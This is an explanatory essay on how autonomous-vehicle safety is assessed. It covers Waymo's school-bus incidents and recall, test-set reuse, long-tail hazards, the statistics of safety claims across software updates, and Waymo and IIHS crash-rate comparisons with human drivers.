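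Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also promised to answer NHTSA's questions and said it would welcome further talks about how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Although "a majority" of the incidents came after the fix, it may still have made them less frequent. The first known incident was on September 22, eight weeks before installation ended, and another 19 weeks passed before the end of March. If the fix had halved the number of incidents per week, there would still have been more of them in the longer period. But Waymo had told NHTSA that the fix would stop the behaviour, and it clearly did not.

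The absence of citations since March is encouraging but hard to interpret. Few school buses run in the summer, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records and reports the violation. Waymo's first known incident did not lead to a citation.

### One symptom, several causes

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus for a reason that the November repair would not have addressed. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

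Waymo had fixed the car's tendency to drive on because it might be blocking somebody. This time the car waited and sent a query to remote staff, and a human gave the wrong answer. An engineer looking only at the outcome would see the same fault in both cases. We do not know how many of the later incidents involved remote staff, or whether they also had other causes. In December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at school buses (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

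Five human drivers also passed the same bus illegally that morning. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that Waymo's record is "perhaps 10x worse" than human drivers', but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. A proper comparison requires the number of times Waymo's cars have met a stopped school bus, which NHTSA has requested but not published.

Koopman also expects a system built on end-to-end learning to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, such as a stop sign on a bus, which means something different from one on a post. He does not claim that this caused the incidents. Waymo's system is not purely end-to-end, and its engineers could describe how a change in prediction had led the car to the wrong decision. With a less readable network, they might have had to guess. The cause they found was plausible, but the behaviour continued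 after they removed it.

Waymo had a similar experience on freeways in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help its cars recognise closures. On May 18, seven of its cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under active construction. This time the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall and began installing new software on June 16.

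Engineers can guard against such partial repairs by testing for the outcome they want to prevent as well as the cause they have found. For school buses, that means varying the direction of approach, the traffic behind the car and the answers from remote staff, and counting every illegal pass as a failure. They can also keep the car out of the situation until they understand it. Waymo did this on freeways, but it refused Austin's request to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Koopman suggests less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding school buses by using the apps that track them.

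### When a test suite wears out

After each violation, engineers can add the scene to their test suite and rerun the suite whenever they retrain the network, which helps them catch known faults that return. But the more often they use the suite to choose between versions, the less well its score predicts how the car will handle new situations.

Suppose they train 100 versions of the taxi's network, all equally good, and each would pass 90% of all possible scenes. They test every version on the same 1,000 scenes. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

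√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000)

or about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 100 will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 92.4%. The engineers choose it and think they have gained 2.4 points. On 1,000 fresh scenes, it would pass about 90% again.

The problem can get much worse when engineers use each result to decide what to try next. In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with artificial data whose labels were random, so no method could truly predict them with more than 50% accuracy. They picked 500 of 10,000 variables that seemed useful in both the training data and the held-out test data, and combined them into a classifier. It scored about 63% on the held-out data, even though the variables matched the labels only by chance.

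The mathematics explains why feedback matters so much. Suppose a suite has n scenes and engineers use it to answer k questions, such as whether each new version passes more scenes. If they fix all the questions in advance, the largest error in the answers grows roughly as

√(log k / n)

If each question can depend on the earlier answers, the error can grow as

√(k / n)

With 10,000 scenes and 1,000 questions, and ignoring constant factors, this is the difference between an error of about 3 percentage points and one of about 32.

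Engineers rarely exploit a test set as thoroughly as that worst case requires. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set for an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set but ranked in nearly the same order. The paper concludes that the new images were probably a little harder and that reuse of the old ones was not the main reason for the drop.

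I worry more about a driving company because its engineers deliberately train on the failures they find. If they add the December 1 recording to the training data and then test on the same street, the car may pass because it has learned that street. According to IEEE Spectrum, Koopman compared training and testing on similar data to memorising flash cards and then repeating them in an exam.

A company therefore needs a sealed set of scenes in addition to its regression suite. It can test each version on the sealed set once, just before release, and should report only the score to the people who train the network. If they need to study the failures, those scenes move to the regression suite and fresh recordings replace them. Dwork and colleagues also propose software that makes a sealed set last longer. It reports the training score when that roughly matches the score on the sealed set, and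 otherwise reports the sealed-set score with some random noise added.

A taxi fleet can easily record another 300 left turns but may need years to record another 300 mattresses falling from car roofs, so the sealed test set will be weakest for rare hazards.

### The long tail

Suppose the taxi cannot handle 1,000 types of hazard, and each occurs once in 10 million miles on average. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles. If the engineers completely fix how the taxi handles one type, the average distance between the remaining hazards rises from 10,000 miles to 10,010. To double the distance, they have to fix 500 types, and they usually have to wait for each one to happen first.

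Real hazards differ in how often they occur, which can slow improvement further. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argues that a "drive/fail/fix" process may never make a car safe enough if much of the danger comes from types of hazard that are each extremely rare. Two imaginary worlds illustrate his argument. In one, the taxi faces only the 1,000 types above. In the other, it also faces 100,000 types that each occur once in a billion miles. In both, the engineers perfectly fix the car's handling of each type the first time the fleet meets it.

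| Miles driven by the fleet | Average miles to the next unrepaired hazard, 1,000 types | The same, with 100,000 rarer types added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 million | 27,000 | 7,400 |
| 50 million | 1.5 million | 10,400 |
| 100 million | 220 million | 11,100 |

In the first world, trial and error works very well. In the second, the engineers make about 4,600 repairs between 50 million and 100 million miles, and the car improves by only about 6%. They work as hard as before and every repair succeeds, but nearly all the remaining hazards are ones the fleet has never encountered.

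Koopman recommends that engineers use the surprises they have seen to imagine whole classes of others, and that the car be able to detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers do not know which of these worlds they are in, but they can get some idea from their own records. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this during their wartime codebreaking work, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose the fleet has recorded N hazards, and N₁ of them belong to types that it has seen exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next hazard will be of a new type is

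N₁ / N

This works because a hazard picked at random from the records would have come as a surprise, given all the others, only if it was the only one of its type. The share of such hazards is N₁ / N.

After 50 million miles in the first world, the fleet would have recorded about 5,000 hazards, with only 34 types seen exactly once, so the estimate is 0.7%. In the second world, it would have recorded about 10,000 hazards, with about 4,790 types seen once, so the estimate is 48%. The engineers can tell the two worlds apart without knowing how many types there are. The estimate works only if they keep counting a type after repairing it.

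Testers who estimate how often new hazards will appear also have to decide what counts as a type of hazard. If they treat every street corner as different, nearly every hazard will count as new. If they group all the school-bus incidents together, they will miss the difference between incidents where the software classified the car as being in the way and incidents where the car received bad advice. The method also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, so an estimate from Phoenix is of little use for a first winter in Boston. It also doesn't predict how bad the new hazards will be.

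Koopman himself accepts a related argument. He told IEEE Spectrum that a company that had simulated 10 billion miles without trouble could argue that any situations it had missed would be rare. That argument depends on whether the simulator can produce those rare situations.

### Can one repair cover many hazards?

In the long-tail calculation, each repair fixes only one type of hazard. Developers of driving networks can object that this undercounts what a repair can fix, because networks generalise. A network that has learned to avoid large objects in the road does not need separate training on mattresses, sofas and ladders. If each repair also fixed 19 related types, the engineers could deal with the 1,000 types in 50 repairs.

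I think this is the best reply to Koopman, and it is probably right for many physical obstacles. It is less convincing for hazards that depend on a special rule. A car that is excellent at avoiding collisions could still pass a stopped school bus, which is dangerous and illegal even if the car hits nobody, so someone has to teach it what the stop arm means.

Generalisation may also bring diminishing returns. Waymo's researchers found predictable improvement with more data, but such improvement can still be slow. If halving the failure rate took ten times as much data each time, a company that had used 100 million miles would need a billion to halve it once and 10 billion to halve it again.

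Because the network uses the same weights in many situations, training it on mattresses can improve its response to ladders but can also make it worse at merging. Engineers can measure both effects by training on mattresses and sofas, leaving every ladder out of the training data, and then testing the new version on ladders and on merges that the old version handled well. The repair has generalized as they hoped if the new version fails less often with ladders and no more often in those merges.

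## How many miles does a safety claim need, and does an update reset the count?

About one person dies on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving taxi fleet can drive for a long time without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers. A company can use simple statistics to calculate how many miles it needs to drive before claiming that its fleet is no more dangerous. The calculation only works if the car and the roads it drives on stay the same, but a company that uses the improvement loop keeps changing the car and usually where it drives.

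### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile. Assume that p is the same for every mile and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The more dangerous the car, the less likely a spotless record. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this happens when np is 3, so

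upper limit ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if the taxi company's cars have driven 10 million miles without a death, the upper limit on their death rate is 30 per 100 million miles. The cars may be far safer than that, but if their true rate were any higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

That is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit. To calculate that chance, the company would also need an estimate, made before the driving began, of how likely the car was to be dangerous, and the rule doesn't include one. The limit also rises with each death, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two.

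### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To bring the upper limit down to that rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

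NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates the latest death rate, for the first half of 2026, at 1.02 per 100 million miles, which raises the requirement slightly, to 294 million miles. A half-year rate can be lower than the full-year rate, though. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, but NHTSA (2026) puts the whole year at 1.10, which gives a requirement of 272 million miles.

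A good car could easily fail this test. A car as safe as human drivers would cause an average of three deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. That chance rises to 22% for a car twice as safe, and to 74% for a car ten times as safe. Kalra and Paddock therefore treat 275 million miles as a minimum, and also calculate how many miles a company would need if some deaths occurred.

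The company might want to measure the death rate to within 20%. At 95% confidence, the relative error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths, so the company would need to record (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100 cars.

A company might instead want to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the car's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

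n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The first number in the brackets sets a 5% limit on the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer. The second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With these values, a car with 20% fewer deaths would need 11 billion miles of testing. If the company accepted a 50% chance of detecting the improvement, it would need 5 billion. A car with only 5% fewer deaths would need 215 billion at the original 80% chance. Large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate, and an exact calculation for a car with half as many deaths gives about 1.8 billion.

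All these figures are based on the assumption that the human death rate is fixed and exactly known. But it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.19 in 2024. It is also an average over all roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, which had a rate of about 23. Kalra and Paddock used the average because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere. The taxi company should compare its cars with human drivers on the streets its cars serve, and if those drivers have a lower death rate than average, it will need more miles.

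### Counting injuries instead of deaths

The rule of three works for any rare event, and the commoner the event, the fewer miles it takes. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles for reported injuries and reported crashes:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any, to match human drivers | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
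| Miles to measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Companies can count airbag deployments in the same way. If human drivers in the district where the taxis operate set off an airbag once every million miles, three million miles without a deployment would be enough to support a claim that the taxis match them.

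A surrogate is an outcome that stands in for a rarer and more serious one. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), a mailing-list discussion of the RAND report, the safety engineer Peter Bishop argued that crashes might be better to count than deaths. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags, which driverless cars will still have, stop many crashes from becoming fatal.

His argument works if the same share of crashes is fatal for both kinds of driver, because

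deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

Human drivers have about one death for every 174 reported crashes. Suppose the taxi crashes half as often, mainly because it avoids low-speed collisions in heavy traffic, but its remaining crashes are more severe and cause one death for every 50 crashes. It then has 95 crashes and 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 74% more deaths than human drivers cause over the same distance. Seat belts and airbags also don't protect pedestrians, and a car can kill a pedestrian without setting off an airbag. A company that relies on surrogates therefore needs to look at how fast its cars were going in each crash and whom they hit, as well as the number of crashes.

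The company must also count the same kinds of crashes for its taxis as for human drivers. People leave many crashes unreported, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that including them raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. If the taxi company logs every scrape and compares the total with police reports, its cars will look worse than they are. Thomas (2016) replied to Bishop in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the two groups must also drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions".

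Takeovers by safety drivers are plentiful but make a much poorer surrogate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons. Nervous drivers take over needlessly, and inattentive ones miss dangers that happen to pass harmlessly. Drivers also grow less watchful as the car improves, so takeovers may become rarer faster than dangerous situations do. A company can also improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

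### Miles belong to a version

In 2016, driving 275 million miles before selling the cars looked impossible. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would cover that distance in only 69 weeks, but the company will change the software during that time.

Suppose this fleet gets a retrained driving network every six weeks. Each version then drives 24 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the rule of three limits its death rate only to

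3 / 24 million = 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles

This is about 12 times the latest human rate. The next version's count starts at zero. A staged release makes the problem slightly worse, because two versions share the miles for part of the six weeks.

Retraining the driving network resets the mile count, but an update that doesn't affect driving, such as a new screen for passengers, does not need to. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) restricts its statistical results to the time between significant updates, and counts both further training and a changed decision threshold as significant.

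Using injuries as a surrogate for deaths reduces the miles needed. In 24 million miles, human drivers would have about 18 reported injuries. If a version has 11 or fewer, the 95% upper limit on its injury rate is below the human rate. Six weeks of driving can therefore be enough to show that a substantially better version has a lower injury rate than human drivers, but not that it has a lower death rate.

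### Pooling versions

The company could add up the miles of all its versions. Twelve versions would drive 288 million miles in 72 weeks, and with no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.04 per 100 million miles. But this limit applies to the average of the twelve versions, and the newest one, which passengers ride in, could have a higher rate.

The average can hide a bad update. Suppose the first eleven versions had a death rate of 0.2 per 100 million miles, and the twelfth has a rate of 5. Over all 288 million miles, the expected number of deaths is 0.53 from the first eleven and 1.2 from the twelfth, or 1.73 in total. The chance of no deaths is e^(−1.73), about 18%. In that case the company would have recorded no deaths, even though the version now on the road was nearly five times as dangerous as human drivers.

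If no update ever made the car more dangerous, the newest version would be at least as safe as the average, and the pooled limit would apply to it too. So pooling is sound if the company can show that each version is no worse than the one before. A falling trend in failures does not show that. Zhao and colleagues point out that a car can improve over many updates and still get worse in the latest one, and that a forecast based on the trend will miss the change until the next failure. Companies do release updates that make a car worse in some way. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after its August 2025 release, although that release may have made them safer in other ways.

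### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a car drives on public roads, engineers usually know something about it from simulation, design analysis and earlier versions. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the road record. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate, then raises the probability of rates that fit the record and lowers the others. But when hardly any deaths occur, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a separate probability for every possible rate.

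Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others at City, University of London, have worked for years on conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious version of the method. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied it to driverless cars. The assessor has to state only two things. The first is θ, the confidence before road testing that the car's death rate is no higher than some target ε. The second is the lowest death rate any car could achieve, which is above zero because a tyre can burst on a motorway however good the software is.

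Very many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the car. For a record without deaths, that prior puts a probability of θ exactly on the target, and the rest just above p, the rate that the company wants to rule out. Cars just above p are the dangerous ones that are hardest to distinguish from acceptable ones. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

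θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the 2013 human rate, the target is 100 times safer, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets it. Suppose the car drives 69 million miles without a death. A car at the target has a 99% chance of managing this, and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. The confidence is therefore

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95

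So the company needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. Changing the assessor's initial confidence, and nothing else, gives very different answers:

| Confidence in the target before driving | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With a prior of 90%, the driving only has to raise confidence to 95%, and nearly half of all cars at the human rate would pass. The taxi company's 24 million miles per version would raise confidence to 92%.

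The company therefore has to explain why anyone should have been 90% sure, before the car went on the road, that it was 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved as safe as their makers expected. They think the best support would come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. For a driving network on its own, there is no long history of similar systems, so 90% confidence would be hard to defend.

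On the same assumptions, with the floor at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because the worst prior now puts the 90% at the floor. A car that good would almost never kill anyone, so even one death makes the dangerous alternative far more likely. If the floor were one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement would be about 920 million. The choice of floor therefore changes the requirement by hundreds of millions of miles, and hardly anyone could say which floor is right.

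### Carrying belief across an update

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a newly updated car. The assessor adds a third statement, which gives their confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no miles of its own. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80%, it needs about 170 million.

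The taxi company could drive 19 million miles in less than five weeks, barely finishing before the next release, but 170 million would take it more than 40 weeks. At 80%, it would do better to ignore the old version and assess the new one from scratch, as long as it could again justify being 90% confident that the system meets the target.

The company would struggle to reach 99% using only its record of past updates. The rule of three applies to updates as it does to miles, so the company would need about 300 consecutive updates that did not make the car more dangerous to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 100 does. At one update every six weeks, that would take about 35 years. The company would also have to know that none of the 300 had raised the death rate, and it cannot measure that. In practice, the confidence has to come from regression tests and simulation, which can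 both miss problems.

The risk also adds up over successive updates. If each update has a 1% chance of making the car worse, there is a roughly 10% chance that at least one of the next ten will.

### The 1993 limits

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they wrote their original paper in response to a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this for one system would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

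*The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argued that no statistical method could avoid such amounts of testing. The paper argued that engineers would need as much testing even if separate teams wrote several versions of a program and the versions voted. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and they failed independently, two would fail together extremely rarely. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, so their programs may fail in the same situations, and checking that they fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as before.

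Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference for any failure rate over another, and the system then runs for a time t without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is

t / (t + s)

So after a system has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only one half. The formula also works for miles. If a version of the taxi has driven 24 million miles without a death, the company can be 95% confident of no deaths for another 1.3 million miles, which its fleet covers in about two days. Assessors can be more confident than this only if they had good reasons to trust the system before the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone had reasons strong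 enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

The arithmetic still holds, but roads are a less demanding case than the one these papers considered. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers have about one death in four million hours, roughly 250 times the aircraft-style limit of one in a billion. Thousands of identical driverless cars can also gather hours at once. Testing alone can therefore show within a year or two that an unchanged car matches human drivers on deaths. Showing that it is 100 times safer would take nearly 30 billion miles without a death, which is too many to drive in any reasonable time.

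Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors combine earlier evidence with a test record without accidentally adding optimistic assumptions. They still need the earlier evidence, and Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify.

### Starting small

None of this helps a company that has not yet driven many miles. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that a company needs to know how safe its car is to justify large-scale operation, but only large-scale operation can settle how safe the car is.

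*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to enter this circle gradually. On the first day, the company needs to be confident only about the next short period, in which a few cars drive a limited distance, rather than about the car's whole life. If that period goes well, the company can justify a longer one with more cars.

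A calculation that Strigini (2025) presented at a workshop on new airliners shows why the early miles are so valuable. Adapted to the taxi, it runs as follows. The company is 90% sure that its new version is 100 times safer than human drivers, but there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood something and the car is ten times as dangerous. Relative to human drivers, the expected death rate is

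0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 1.01

Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the company is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how badly a thorough safety assessment can go wrong. Driving without a death makes that possibility less likely, because a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have only about a 9% chance of driving 24 million miles without one. If the taxi drives that far without a death, the chance that the company was wrong falls from 10% to about 1%, and the expected death rate falls to about a tenth of the human rate.

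So 24 million miles is a good test for a disastrous version but a poor one for a slightly worse version. A car twice as dangerous as human drivers would cover that distance without a death about 61% of the time. If the car were ten times as dangerous, the company should expect two or three deaths over those miles, which is a strong reason to begin with far fewer cars and to watch injuries and near misses from the first day.

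### Different roads, different weather

Every calculation so far has treated one mile as being like any other. Suppose the taxi injures 30 people per 100 million miles on dry roads and 300 in heavy rain. In a desert city where 1% of miles are wet, its overall rate is about 33, well below the national human rate of 77. In a city where 20% of miles are wet, the rate is 84. The software is identical in both. (Human drivers have more crashes in the rain too, so the company would need a new benchmark as well.)

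The company could not have foreseen this from its desert miles, because only 240,000 of the 24 million were wet. Even if nobody was hurt in those wet miles, the rule of three would only put an upper limit of 1,250 per 100 million miles on the injury rate in the rain.

Companies often expand to new cities. Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026 and planned to add London, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. Zhao and colleagues' method for updates also applies to a new city, with the same figures. An assessor who is 99% confident that the new city is no more dangerous for the car needs about 19 million miles of driving there, while one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million. But it is hard to see what would justify even 80% confidence if the car has never driven on the left or in snow.

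In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects to any method that uses a single accident rate for all miles, including the conservative one. In his invented example, a fleet drives in five kinds of conditions, with accident rates set far higher than real ones to keep the numbers small. The assessor initially expects 10% of the driving to be in the most dangerous conditions. The fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, but 25% of those miles are in the most dangerous conditions.

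If the assessor assumes a single accident rate for all miles, 500 miles without an accident can only lower the expected rate. When Popov tracks each kind of condition separately, the expected rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per thousand miles. The fleet has done slightly better than expected in dangerous conditions, but the assessor now expects to meet them in about 23% of miles instead of 10%. This increase is reasonable if the 500 miles are a fair sample of how people will use the cars. If the company chose difficult conditions on purpose to test the cars, the mix of miles is not evidence about future trips, and the assessor should ignore it.

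Many of a fleet's miles are also driven in the same conditions. A fleet may have three dry months in a row, and its cars may all meet the same storm on the same day. Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when an assessor doubts that outcomes are independent. They modeled a single yes-or-no safety decision rather than a whole car. The assessor's confidence rises with each success at first but eventually falls, because an extremely long run without a failure may mean only that conditions have stayed easy.

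The taxi company could address this by keeping a separate count for each city and each kind of weather, but each count would then have fewer miles. If it divides one version's 24 million miles equally among ten cities, and a fifth of the miles in each are wet, it has 480,000 wet miles per city. Even with no injuries in those miles, the upper limit on the injury rate would be 625 per 100 million miles, about eight times the national human rate. To reduce that limit, the company has to assume that rain is much the same in every city and combine the cities' counts, or wait longer before it changes the software.

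## What does the record of driverless cars on public roads show?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets they serve. Waymo's own figures support this, and so does a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent nonprofit research organisation. There is much less evidence about deaths and freeway driving, and outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for the other companies now running driverless taxis.

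### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. It also estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes with any reported injury, a reduction of 82%.

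Each percentage and difference together give the underlying counts. Before rounding, the reduction in serious crashes is 94.8%, so the number expected from human drivers is

55 / 0.948 ≈ 58

and Waymo had 58 − 55 = 3. The same calculation works for the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
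| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They account for random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the figures for human drivers.

The count of three may be slightly too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), by a Texas injury lawyer, identifies four Waymo entries labelled as serious with hospitalisation in federal crash reports for June 2025 to July 2026. If Waymo left out all four, including them would still leave a reduction of 88%.

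### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties it serves. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. It then makes three choices that strongly affect the result.

It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. If a Waymo drives 100 miles and a human driver then hits it, that is one crash in 100 Waymo miles. Comparing this with the human figure of one crash in 200 miles would make the Waymo look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, although it crashed as often as each of them.

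Waymo also corrects its benchmark for injury crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the benchmark includes 100 for every 68 in the police records. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes in which an airbag deploys or someone is seriously injured.

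Finally, Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Dense districts usually have more crashes, which matters for a taxi service that works mainly downtown. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. None of its current cities gets much snow.

The benchmark represents the average driver, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the comparison does not show that a Waymo drives better than a careful human. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for human drivers of recent-model cars, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from newer cars.

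Waymo no longer compares its minor crashes with a human benchmark. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), a June 2025 change to federal reporting rules set different damage thresholds for different kinds of crashes, and no human data follow the same rules. Waymo also considered this benchmark its least trustworthy because people don't report many minor crashes.

### The Insurance Institute study

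In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead left the human police records as they were and tried to work out which driverless crashes would have appeared in them.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and if no two did, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos.

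Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate in the same cities was 4.06. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The results varied between cities:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
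| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

Waymo had too few crashes in Austin to show much about its safety there. It had two, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

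The result depends heavily on how the researchers judged the crash descriptions. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes left after the exclusions would have given a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, while counting only the 25 they were sure about would have given 0.5. Teoh and colleagues consider their count conservative because many of the crashes they included had no recorded police involvement. But police were involved in 16% of the crashes they left out, and they left out far more crashes than they counted. Applying their percentages to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, which would make Waymo's rate about 59% lower than the human rate rather than 68% lower. Police may attend some minor crashes because the car has no driver, so 83 could be too high.

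Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but part of that reduction comes from cars with nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymos in the crashes, 31 were empty. About 19% of the crashes with empty cars involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of those with occupied cars. If the crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as the others, the reduction would have been roughly 74%. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty cars do not affect Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag crashes in this way.

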